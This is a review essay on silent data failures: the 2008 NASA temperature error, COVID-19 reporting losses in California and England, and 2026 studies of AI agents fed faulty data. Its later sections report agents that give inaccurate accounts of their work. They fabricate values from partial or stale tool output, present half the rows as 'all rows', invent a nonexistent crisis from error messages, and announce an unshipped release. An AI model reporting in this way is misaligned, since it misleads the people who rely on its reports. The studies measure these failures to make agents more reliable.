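In November 2008, NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) published a global temperature for October that was 0.78°C above its long-term baseline. It withdrew the figure within a day. GISS takes its station readings from a file that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) compiles from national weather services' reports. For many stations, most of them in Russia, the October value in that file was a copy of September's. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at GISS, wrote in *Mountains and molehills* (2008) that GISS processed the file as normal.

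RealClimate (2008), the blog where Schmidt's account appeared, counted 90 of 908 stations with the same value in both months. In a typical year there were about 16, presumably in places where the two months have similar temperatures. The two months normally differ in Siberia, but a table of GISS figures on a partisan blog by lawhawk (2008) lists the Russian station Olenek at 3.1°C in both months of 2008. Its temperature in October 2007 was −9.0°C.

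Each repeated value was a real temperature from the right station, in the right units, but listed under the wrong month. A reader who saw Olenek's row on its own would probably have noticed the error, but the global figure combined it with hundreds of stations whose values were correct.

Schmidt places the error somewhere between the weather services and NOAA's file. A leaked email by the climate scientist Jones (2008) gives a more detailed explanation, which he had heard from a colleague at NOAA's data centre. In this account, Russia first sent September's data in its October message and then sent a correct message, but NOAA's system did not replace the old values with the new ones.

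The data centre had once used the latest message to replace all earlier ones. If a country sent a correction to its air pressure alone, it left the other fields in the message empty, and the empty fields replaced good values. The later rule avoided this but risked keeping stale data.

Readers outside GISS found the repeated values. Scientific American's *Global warming data blunder* (2008) describes climate change sceptics objecting to the unusually warm month. Science journalist Appell (2008), in his post *Temperature Data*, praised the bloggers for a good catch but added that people should check unusually low temperatures just as closely, and probably wouldn't. If he is right, an equally large error that made October look cold could have lasted longer, because the most motivated checkers would have had less reason to look.

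### Laboratory records that never arrived

In the summer of 2020, California counted COVID-19 cases from laboratory records sent to a state database called CalREDIE. On 25 July a server outage delayed the records. Staff made temporary technical changes to speed them up, then forgot to reverse them. The state's health secretary, Mark Ghaly, said the leftover changes caused further delays and a large backlog (Los Angeles Times, *California vows to fix coronavirus reporting system amid huge backlog*, 2020).

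A second fault overlapped with this one. Between 31 July and 4 August the state received no data from Quest Diagnostics, one of its largest commercial laboratories, as Ghaly explained in CapRadio's *California grapples with COVID-19 data error resulting in undercounts* (2020). Quest's records could not get through because the state had failed to renew a certificate, a digital credential that proves one computer's identity to another and expires on a fixed date.

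A missing positive test lowers the case count just as a real fall in infections would, and people were hoping for a fall. The fault made the state's case counts too low, but other figures it published were still right, including the 5,932 COVID-19 patients in hospital it reported on 6 August. A reader who trusted the hospital figure had no obvious reason to distrust the case count.

The state's health department had warned counties of data problems as early as 15 July, but Ghaly said he learned of the fault on 3 August, according to KFF Health News' *California’s data failures stymie efforts to curb the virus*. Because of the undercount, California froze the list it used to tell counties whether schools and businesses could open, and school districts could not apply for permission to teach young children in person without an up-to-date list, according to EdSource's *Data glitches delay whether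 California districts can seek waiver for in-person instruction* (2020).

The state renewed the certificate and reversed the temporary changes. It also introduced notifications for future system changes and a system to validate the data, according to LAist. By 12 August it had processed roughly 300,000 delayed records, a total that includes both positive and negative results (California Department of Public Health, *State Officials Announce Latest COVID-19 Facts*, 2020). The state's top public health officer resigned.

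In England, a laboratory database passed positive COVID-19 test results to a second system, which contact tracers used to phone patients and find out who else they might have infected. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, almost 16,000 positive cases were not transferred. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, explain that the health authorities were using an Excel spreadsheet, which can hold only a fixed number of rows, and that cases beyond the limit were cut off. The authorities discovered this on 3 October.

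The rows that fit were complete and correct, so the tracers had plenty of ordinary cases to work on. Patients still received their results as usual, so they had no reason to complain. The lost records made up around 15 to 20% of all cases in the period.

### How much harm the lost English cases did

The harm from a wrong report is usually hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if the report had been right. The spreadsheet error comes close to an experiment because the row limit cut off cases regardless of who the patients were, and some areas lost many more cases than others. Two research teams have used this variation to estimate the harm, and their estimates differ widely.

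*Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021) compared areas that lost more cases with similar areas that lost fewer. If late tracing lets the virus spread, the areas that lost more should have more infections and deaths in the following weeks. Fetzer and Graeber estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths, or nearly eight infections for each lost case and one death for every ten or eleven lost cases. Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* concludes that contact tracing may matter even more than people had thought.

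Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed individuals instead. They matched 15,285 of the lost cases to tracing records and compared them with 43,742 cases from the same days that had gone through normally. They looked for infections, hospital admissions and deaths among these patients' contacts, and among the contacts of any of those contacts who became infected.

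The error delayed the completion of tracing from a typical three days after the test to six. It also reduced the share of patients' contacts that tracers reached from 58% to 51%. The researchers expected most of the harm to fall on the contacts of people who had caught the virus without knowing they were at risk.

| Contacts of the people whom the original patients infected | Late tracing | Normal tracing |
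|---|---|---|
| Infected, all contacts | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Infected, same household | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Infected, other households | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Admitted to hospital | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Died within 28 days | 0 of 6,045 | 3 of 21,201 |

The only clear sign of harm is among contacts from other households, whose odds of infection were 1.36 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.69). This makes sense, since a warning does little for someone who already lives with an infected person. But the group included only 1,388 people, so a difference of two percentage points comes to about 28 infections.

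Findlater and colleagues recorded about 3,100 infections among the contacts of late-traced cases over the two steps, including any that the delay did not cause. Ten of the original patients' contacts died within 28 days, a slightly lower rate than among the contacts of normally traced cases. If the error did cause 125,000 extra infections, nearly all must have been among people no patient had named as a contact, or further down the chain of infection.

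That is possible, because an epidemic can multiply a small number of early infections, and a comparison of areas includes people whom no patient named as a contact. The normally traced cases were also an imperfect comparison, because their tracing was slow too. If tracing at that speed prevented few infections, a further delay could not do much damage, even though a fast system might have saved many lives. Several of the study's authors also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, the successor to the body responsible for the error.

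The larger estimate also faces strong objections. Infections were already rising across England, and faster in some regions than others, so areas that lost many cases might have got worse anyway. Findlater and colleagues also point out that Fetzer and Graeber counted all cases with test samples from 20 to 27 September as affected, whereas the lost records were only some of the cases from 25 September to 2 October.

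A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, called the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive. It included one natural experiment on a tracing failure, which it rated high quality, and judged that the results did not suggest a benefit from tracing. Individual patient records suggest that the figure of 1,500 deaths is much too high, but they can't rule out a smaller effect in the wider population.

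### How the faults came to light

| Case | Faulty data | Why it looked normal | Time to discovery | Who noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Estimated position instead of a satellite one | The position kept moving along the planned route | About 33 hours | The crew, after running aground | Autopilot software, and which receivers it may use |
| United Airlines, 2008 | Article without its 2002 date | The page showed the current date | About 33 hours until the alert, then minutes | United and investors | Google removed the article |
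| GISS, 2008 | September temperatures in October's column | Real temperatures in the right format | Under a day from publication | Outside readers | GISS withdrew the figure, and NOAA began correcting its file |
| Quakebot, 2017 | Year 2025 instead of 1925 | Official alert in the usual format | Soon after publication | Other newsrooms and the USGS | The USGS planned a software fix |
| California, 2020 | Missing laboratory records | Missing cases resemble falling infections | About nine days after the outage | State officials | Renewed certificate, change notifications, data validation |
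| England, 2020 | Rows missing from a spreadsheet | The remaining rows were complete | About eight days | Health authorities | Tracers received the missing cases late |

All six cases became public because the wrong output affected something that many people were watching, such as a ship, a share price or an epidemic. A wrong total in a company's morning sales report rarely gets such attention. If half of 10 serious faults came to light, but only 1% of 1,000 minor ones, the public record would show 5 serious faults and 10 minor ones. A third of the recorded faults would be serious, compared with about 1% of all faults.

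So these cases can't show how often silent failures happen, and the times to discovery in the table are probably shorter than usual.

The United article was on Google News with the wrong date for more than a day and did no harm until a reporter happened to find it with a two-word search.

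## What audits and production records of AI agents show

Most AI agents report to only one person or a few, so researchers have to look for their silent failures. In 2026, one developer described silent failures he had found in his own assistant, a research team tested the scientific databases that agents consult, and another team measured the age of the web pages behind AI search answers.

### One assistant over eight weeks

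*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu built on OpenClaw and runs himself. The assistant has run on one Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, summarise it with language models and send digests through messaging apps. The code has 4,286 unit tests, each of which checks that one small piece of code does what it should, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules.

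The failures date from 9 April to 2 June. In each, something was wrong for a time while all the automated indicators were green. Wu groups them by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Failures | Example | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mac behaved differently from the development machine | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped at a malformed character and took the monitoring program down with it | 7 days |
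| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then carried on without its filter | 5 days |
| A program dropped the error or removed its cause | 5 | A digest failed with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which did not mention the used-up quota behind it | 2 days |
| The error turned into plausible content | 4 | A fallback program filled a weekly review with leftover headings | Weeks |
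| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool did not work | 8 | macOS blocked backups to an external drive | 60 days |

The backup failure lasted so long partly because macOS also blocked the programs Wu used to investigate it. They returned nothing, and his system recorded this as a normal result. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before he found the cause in the operating system's log.

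Another failure involved OpenClaw's heartbeat. After finishing a task, the agent wrote a note saying so in a file it named HEARTBEAT.md, the name OpenClaw reserves for the heartbeat checklist. Once the file had text in it, the model received the heartbeat instruction and answered every user message with HEARTBEAT_OK. OpenClaw removed that token as usual, so the user received no replies for 13 hours.

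### How an error became a news story

Wu considers the fourth group in the table the most dangerous. His main example began with a nightly job that looks for themes in about 290 notes:

1. The job sent the notes to a language model in batches and asked for the main points of each. One note, copied from a web page, contained half of a two-part character code.
2. The program writing the request stopped at that character, so the request went out cut short.
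3. The receiving server returned error 400, which means a malformed request. At this stage the failure was still signalled.
4. The job printed the error message on the same output channel as its results. The program that had started the job saved everything on that channel, so lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" took the place of the main points.
5. A second request gave those lines to a model and asked it to find connections between different fields. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
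6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as an ordinary digest.

The language model at step 5 accepted a page of error messages because it accepts any text. When asked for themes, it produced one that fit the wording of the messages. A script that expected numbers would probably have crashed.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than gray failure. In a gray failure the observer sees no sign of trouble, but here the reader got a well-written report about an imaginary problem instead of the real one. Measuring how often models do this takes experiments with planted faults, since one incident can't show frequency.

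Two other cases began when unlabeled text reached a model. In one, the assistant saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told him to change a security setting on the Mac. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns more generally that old stored information can override new evidence because nothing marks it as expired.

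In the other case, a model writing a digest received a list of the day's research papers relevant to the user's project. Although every item it received was true, the model inferred that the project "must have shipped" and announced a public release, with a version number that existed only in the project's internal notes.

Only three of the four cases in this group fit Wu's description of them as fabrication by language models. In the fourth, the weekly review, the model call failed, and a simple program picked out leftover headings, presented them as the review, and recorded that the model had done the work. So a fixed script can also produce a plausible false report, if a programmer has written such a fallback.

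### Who noticed, and how late

Wu estimated that a person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Typical remarks were "this digest looks shallow" and "didn't receive yesterday's analysis". He later set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, without doing any programming, and this kept finding more than the automated checks did.

The comparison with the tests is not entirely fair, because a fault caught by a unit test never became a silent failure. The tests' share of discoveries is therefore close to zero by definition, and nobody counted how many faults they stopped. The 70% does show that once a fault had got past the automated checks, a reader was the most likely to find it.

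Wu also reviewed the first 15 failures to see whether the governance checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks could not have fully caught any of the failures and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault, though the checks Wu added afterwards would block most repeats.

Tests can miss faults in an agent's work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of agents working on security-related tasks and identified 170 silent failures, in which the work passed its unit tests despite a security fault.

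Readers who don't know what a digest should have contained can still notice a missing message, a thin digest or an odd layout, but they can't see that a reservoir level is from last Friday. Wu's figure is therefore good evidence that people notice reports that look wrong, but much weaker evidence that they notice wrong reports that look right. The weekly review, for example, passed casual inspection for weeks.

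Wu puts the time to discovery at between 13 hours and 60 days, though he also describes an outage that lasted nine hours because three separate alarms failed. He thinks the delay depends more on whether anything was checking that part of the system than on how complicated the code was. Ordinary programming errors showed up at the next run. The long-lived faults were in places no test covered, such as the operating system's permissions or the step between finishing a job and scheduling it. One new daily job passed its tests but never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler.

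Finding a fault took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it, so *D* in the formula for the share of wrong reports would consist almost entirely of the time before anyone noticed the fault.

Wu's records also omit faults that nobody has found yet. The system was about 14 weeks old when he stopped collecting data, so his records could not include a fault that takes six months to notice. The 22 cases come from one computer and one operator, who says he may be unusually attentive. He classified the cases with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no independent person checked the results. Detailed accounts of each failure are public, so others can check the mechanisms, but the percentages could be quite different in another system.

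### Looking for faults in scientific databases

Wu had to wait for faults to surface, but Singh and colleagues searched for them in an audit of scientific databases. Several of the earlier examples of missing rows and fields come from that audit. The audit used ToolUniverse, a collection of wrappers that connect agents to scientific databases and other research tools.

The researchers randomly sampled 63 databases and tools. For each one, an AI agent read the manuals, release notes and reported bugs, and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to differ. It turned each suspected fault into a question a scientist might ask. Another agent, running on one of Google's smaller Gemini models, then tried to answer the question using ToolUniverse. The questions did not mention completeness, because a hint would have changed the behaviour being tested.

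The researchers ran four more questions about the fault if it appeared, with different inputs where possible, and two more if it did not. An AI agent judged the results, and for 15 of the databases two of the researchers repeated the tests and reviewed the agent's judgements. All 91 confirmed failures, out of 198 test cases, come from these 15 databases.

Missing data or fields was the most common type, with 38 cases, followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. Some of the missing information was needed to interpret a number. For example, the API for Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returned values without their unit.

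In five cases, the agent misread data that had arrived intact. ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on how proteins bind to DNA, gives a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where *q* measures how likely a result is to be a false positive. A score of 500 therefore means *q* = 10⁻⁵⁰, which is overwhelming statistical evidence. The agent read the score as a raw count of 500.

Of the 91 failures, 52 were in APIs, 25 were in wrappers, and 11 were in the databases themselves or the agent's interpretation. The researchers could not place the other three. These counts do not show that agents rarely cause silent failures. The search for suspected faults compared documentation, APIs and wrappers, so it was bound to find mostly faults in APIs and wrappers. Each question also concerned a single database, and an agent that has to combine several has more opportunities to make mistakes.

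The boundary between the two layers is also uncertain. The paper attributes the limit on search results in the Electron Microscopy Data Bank to the API in one place and to the wrapper in another. Someone has to know which one causes the incomplete answers in order to fix them.

The paper is also inconsistent in describing the 15 databases both as randomly selected and as selected because their documentation pointed to faults worth investigating. Either way, the 46% failure rate is the share of suspected faults that proved real, so ordinary questions may go wrong far less often.

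### How a capped list becomes a claim about everything

Singh and colleagues give the example of an API that holds 10,000 records and returns the first 1,000. The agent then writes about "the records", and the reader takes this to mean all of them. No component has made an obvious error, since the API applied its limit, the wrapper passed on what it received, and the agent described the rows accurately. But a limit on how much data the API sends becomes a claim about how much data exists, which the researchers call "silent amplification".

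If an agent retrieves only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, the harm depends on what its report claims. "There are at least 1,000 records" is still true, but "there are 1,000 records" is wrong by a factor of ten. An average of the first 1,000 may be nearly right if they are typical of the rest, or badly wrong if the API lists the newest records first.

Claims that something does not exist are especially risky when an agent receives only part of the data. Suppose it receives the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and five of the 10,000, scattered at random, mention a particular side effect. The chance that none of the five is in the first 1,000 is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so even an agent that read every row it received would report, more often than not, that no record mentions the side effect.

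An empty search result can also lead to a wrong report. In one test, the agent had to find studies on ClinicalTrials.gov with violations of FDAAA 801, a US legal requirement to register clinical trials and publish their results. The agent searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and got no results. A report based on that search could easily state that there were no violations.

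### Old web pages in search answers

Scheduled agents also take facts from the web, usually through a search service that fetches pages for them. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested how old those pages are with the services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to software developers. The tests started between 15 September and 10 November 2026.

For the main tests, which did not include Google, the researchers set up two websites and put unguessable codes in the pages. They asked a service about a page, changed the page and its codes, and later asked again. An answer with an old code must have come from an old copy of the page. The website's log also showed whether the service had requested the page again.

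OpenAI's service began to give updated answers about 30 minutes after a page changed. Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more, and Anthropic's kept its copies of ordinary web pages for over three days. A daily report that relied on such a copy could repeat Monday's figures on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. All three services also reused pages fetched for one customer to answer other customers, so an agent may get an old copy even the first time it asks about a page.

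Website owners can do little about this. Chen and colleagues tried 19 combinations of the caching instructions that websites send with their pages, and none affected OpenAI's or xAI's service. Anthropic's service began to follow one instruction, `no-store`, in mid-October, but it still used a copy more than ten days old for a public website that sends the same instruction.

In about 60% of the follow-up questions where OpenAI's service fetched the new version of a page, it still answered from the old one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the service answers from its stored copy and uses the fetch to update that copy for the next question, but they can't see inside the service to confirm this. The `stale-while-revalidate` instruction has the same effect, and either mechanism could leave a daily report one day behind.

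The services also store errors. The researchers made a page fail, repaired it and requested it again. Anthropic's service continued to report the page as broken for as long as the test ran, up to about 11 hours. A morning report that a supplier's website is down may therefore describe a fault that the supplier fixed the previous evening.

Answers could also be incomplete. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a long page and did not mention the rest. None of the three services could read text that a page adds with JavaScript. OpenAI's service rejected some file types, including CSV, but it identified them as unsupported in its answers, which is much safer for an unattended report than a partial reading.

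### Telling stale answers from wrong ones

A wrong answer may be an old value, or the model may have misread or invented it. A fresh copy of the page would correct only an old value. The researchers could use the codes to tell these errors apart on their own websites, but they had to find other methods for real websites.

One method used eight public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. The researchers asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days, and recorded the true values every five minutes. If an answer matched the value from eight hours earlier, for example, they counted it as eight hours stale. A misread digit could also make a number look old, but it is unlikely to produce a similar delay repeatedly. The researchers excluded Google's answers for one counter, which gives a time, because they were years off and matched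 no value the counter had ever had.

Their other method used the homepages of 90 popular websites that change often. They first asked a question that gave the service a copy of a page, waited 20 minutes, and then asked it to quote a few words from a part of the page that changes. At the same time, they asked the same question with a random tag added to the page's address. The services treat the tagged address as a new page and fetch it, so this control question shows how well the service can quote the page from a fresh copy.

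An answer counted as stale only if the control answer matched the current page and the normal answer did not. The reverse, a correct normal answer with an incorrect control answer, can't be due to an old copy. Misquotations and other random mistakes should produce both patterns about equally often, so if the first pattern is clearly more common, that is evidence of staleness.

| Service | Typical delay on the counters | Homepages judged stale | Homepages with the reverse pattern |
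|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Near zero | 17 | 13 |
| OpenAI | About 1 hour | 10 | 9 |
| xAI | About 8 hours | 12 | 4 |
| Anthropic | About 11 hours | 20 | 3 |

If the two patterns were equally likely, a split as uneven as Anthropic's would occur about once in 2,000 tries, and one as uneven as xAI's about once in 13. The homepage results for Google and OpenAI are consistent with no staleness. OpenAI's delay shows up on the counters but not on the homepages, which suggests the homepage method is too crude to detect short delays.

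The researchers' method could be checked on Anthropic's service, which tells developers when it fetched each page. In 65% of the service's answers about the homepages, the copy it used was more than an hour old, and in 7% it was more than a week old. The fetch times showed that about three quarters of the answers the researchers had judged stale really were. But the researchers had found only half of the stale answers, even though they had a fresh copy of the page for comparison, which the reader of a morning report doesn't have.

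Citations did not show whether xAI's service had read the page. The service cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% in which it reported being unable to read it.

Chen and colleagues can't tell how often people receive stale answers in ordinary use, because that depends on which pages they ask about and how many others have asked recently. Their own websites were new, and the services may treat established ones differently. Anthropic's behaviour also changed during the study, which shows how quickly such measurements can go out of date.

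At the time of the tests, only one of the four services, Anthropic's, gave developers the time of each fetch, and none showed it to ordinary users. An agent using one of the other three can't say when the information it found on the web was current, unless the page itself has a reliable date.

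## Experiments that give AI agents faulty data

Several research teams have planted faults in the responses that agents receive to find out how often agents write false reports based on faulty data, as Wu's assistant did.

### One broken call in each run

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a small working computer for agents to use, with real files, databases, a web server and a command line. They wrote 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls needed ranged from two to seven. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed.

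In each run, the researchers introduced one of nine faults into a chosen call. Three were temporary, such as a locked database, and each retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six were permanent. One of these, which the researchers call partial success, cut rows from a result or changed the scale of its numbers without reporting an error. An agent that repeated the call got degraded data again.

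The researchers tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model attempted each task three times with each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then compared each final answer with the truth. An answer counted as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

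| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ended with an error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
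| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabrications as any other fault. When the computer denied permission, the agents rarely completed the task, but they usually admitted that they hadn't.

The models also differed in how often they fabricated answers, which an operator who looked only at success rates would hardly notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0% against 5.5%). When Haiku did not get the right answer, it gave a false one about half the time, compared with about one time in six for DeepSeek.

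Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so neither explains much of it.

The 38.3% figure for partial data is probably too low. In 17 of the 324 runs with this fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate in those runs was about 56%. But some of the wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes that the agent would have made even with good data.

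### How 48,750 became 32,000

In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but a truncated read gave it only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly and reported that revenue "across all rows" was $32,000. The true total was $48,750, so the reported figure was 34% too low.

As with the capped list of records, the agent mistakenly described the rows it received as all of them. The error is hard to spot from the total alone, because revenue of 32,000 is as believable as the full 48,750. Doubling the figure to make up for the missing half of the rows wouldn't have worked, since those rows held only about a third of the revenue.

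An agent that suspected a problem could have counted the rows with the standard line-counting program on the computer's command line.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a failing call were less likely to invent a value, even though retrying used up their limited steps. With permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and admitted failure in 82.2%. Agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%.

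The researchers conclude that most fabrications start much earlier, when the agent first receives faulty data and accepts it as valid without retrying or giving a warning. They call this silent ingestion.

The retry figures alone are weak evidence for it. A call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so the agent has no failed call to retry, and these runs mostly fall in the group with few retries regardless of the agent's reasoning. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulted call when it returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

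Most of the 554 runs, however, contained no fabrication. Some of those agents may have noticed the problem and switched to another source. That would have been better than repeating the call, which would only have returned degraded data again. Silent ingestion therefore explains the fabrications well, but it probably doesn't describe all 554 runs.

A further test gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 27 of the tasks and broke the same call in the same tool, changing only what came back:

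| What the agent received | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Only the payload changed, so it must have caused the difference. The share of honest failures is about the same in all three rows. A clear refusal mostly turned fabrications into correct answers, presumably because an agent that knows a route is closed looks for the other one.

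The effect depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none when told plainly that the data was unavailable. The smaller Llama model fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and still did so in 33% when told the data was unavailable.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Agents like these normally write out some reasoning before each action. Kaynar and colleagues repeated the experiment without this step. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% with reasoning, 45.5% without), but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Honest failures must therefore have fallen from 37.1% to about 29%. With partial data, fabrications rose from 38% to 52%. The researchers think that writing out its reasoning gives an agent the chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

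Kraishan (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Three models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

But the two experiments measured different things. Kraishan used another language model to judge what the agent wrote just after the faulty call, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. Kraishan compared related models and found a clear difference in only one of the three families, Alibaba's Qwen. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer and compared each model with itself. The final answer is the better measure for someone who reads only the finished report, and reasoning helped on that measure.

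### Faults with and without an error code

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether a failure is signalled. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of an account or the stock of a product. The model had to call a tool to get the value, but the tool returned something unusable on every attempt, so the only honest answer was that the value could not be obtained.

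The main results cover 688 of the questions. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model that declined for that reason gave a true explanation.

An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value the data could not support or refused with a false excuse, such as a privacy policy that didn't exist. Nearly all the dishonest answers gave unsupported values. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a short "deployment" prompt, like one a company might write, that told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

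| What the tool returned | Envelope | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | Success | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | Success | 23.3% |
| Stale or expired data | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | Success | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |

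Each row covers 86 questions. The overall rate was 14.1%, but this depends on the mix of faults. The average rate for the six faults marked as successes was 18.8%.

The result for stale or expired data is more worrying for a reader of reports than the highest figure in the table. Sethi and colleagues counted it as fabrication if the model passed on an unusable value as the answer, so "The balance is [REDACTED]" would count, even though any reader can see that something is wrong with it. The model gave a dishonest answer to 16 of the 86 questions with stale or expired data, and readers would have had a much harder time catching those because a balance from last month looks like any other balance.

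The judge also found only one model answer in 5,111 that gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

The instructions made some difference. With a neutral prompt that did not mention the tool's output, the overall rate fell from 14.1% to 10.2%. The rate for stale or expired data fell from 18.6% to 7.0%, but this was a change from only 16 answers to 6, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents, the rate was 24.7%, although the researchers measured it somewhat differently. They also read the standard prompts of nine such toolkits and found that none included instructions for when a tool fails. Adding a single instruction to state whether the retrieval had worked removed nearly all of the dishonesty.

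### Is a signalled failure always safe?

An error code doesn't always protect the reader, despite the zeros in the table. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated in 14.7% of runs after a timeout and 15.3% after a denied permission, though both faults came with an error message.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value from one tool, so after an error the model had nothing to build an answer from. Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents longer tasks and another way to finish them, so an agent could respond sensibly to the error and then make a mistake while trying the alternative. Their smaller Llama model, which fabricated the most, was also much weaker than the others.

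Kraishan's experiment supports the general pattern with other tasks and models. He ran 1,920 trials in simulated environments such as a travel agency and a stock-trading account. Some faults produced an error message, while others made the tool return a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Some of the 58.8% may therefore be false alarms that coincided with a real fault, so the agents probably spot wrong values less often than that.

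Kraishan also checked whether each simulated environment ended in the right state, for instance with the right flights booked. A wrong value made little difference. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. He points out that a value an agent only reads affects what it reports, not what it does. Developers who test an agent by its actions could therefore miss the faults that matter for a report.

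### Why truncation was harmful in one study and not in the other

Kaynar and colleagues found that missing data was the worst fault for their agents, at 38.3%. Among the unsignalled faults that Sethi and colleagues tested, truncation was the least harmful, at 3.5% (3 of 86 answers).

The results fit together if one looks at what was left after the cut. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value and cut the response off before it. A model asked for the stock of copper pipe might receive this:

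```
{"status": "ok", "data": {"item": "copper pipe", "uni
```

There is no number to report here, so the value is visibly absent. In the revenue example, however, half of the rows arrived intact. An agent can still add them up, and nothing in the total shows that the other half is missing.

The danger of a gap in the data depends on whether the calculation still works without the missing rows. Totals, counts, averages and maximums can be calculated from whatever rows remain, but looking up one named record returns no value if that record is missing.

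A morning report is mostly totals, counts and averages, so if this explanation is right, 38.3% is a better guide than 3.5% to how an agent would handle the note about three reservoirs when one of them is missing.

No experiment has tested the explanation directly. The two teams used different models, instructions and task lengths, and any of these could account for part of the gap. The closest test changed only the payload, and a misleading fragment led to nearly twice as many fabrications as an empty result in the same tasks.

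### Telling a stale answer from a reasoning error

On real websites, Chen and colleagues could only estimate how many wrong answers came from old data. To study stored copies, Singh and colleagues built ChurnBench, a simulated company in which researchers can check each answer.

The simulator records every change in the company in order, so an ordinary program can work out the right answer to any question for any past moment. For each question the agent answers, the researchers calculate the right answer at two times, when the agent responded and when the system last refreshed the records the agent used.

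Suppose the company has 100 software licences. They cost $40 each when the system last refreshed its prices and cost $50 each now. The question is how much the licences cost in total.

| Agent's answer | True at the last refresh | True now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | No | Yes | Correct |
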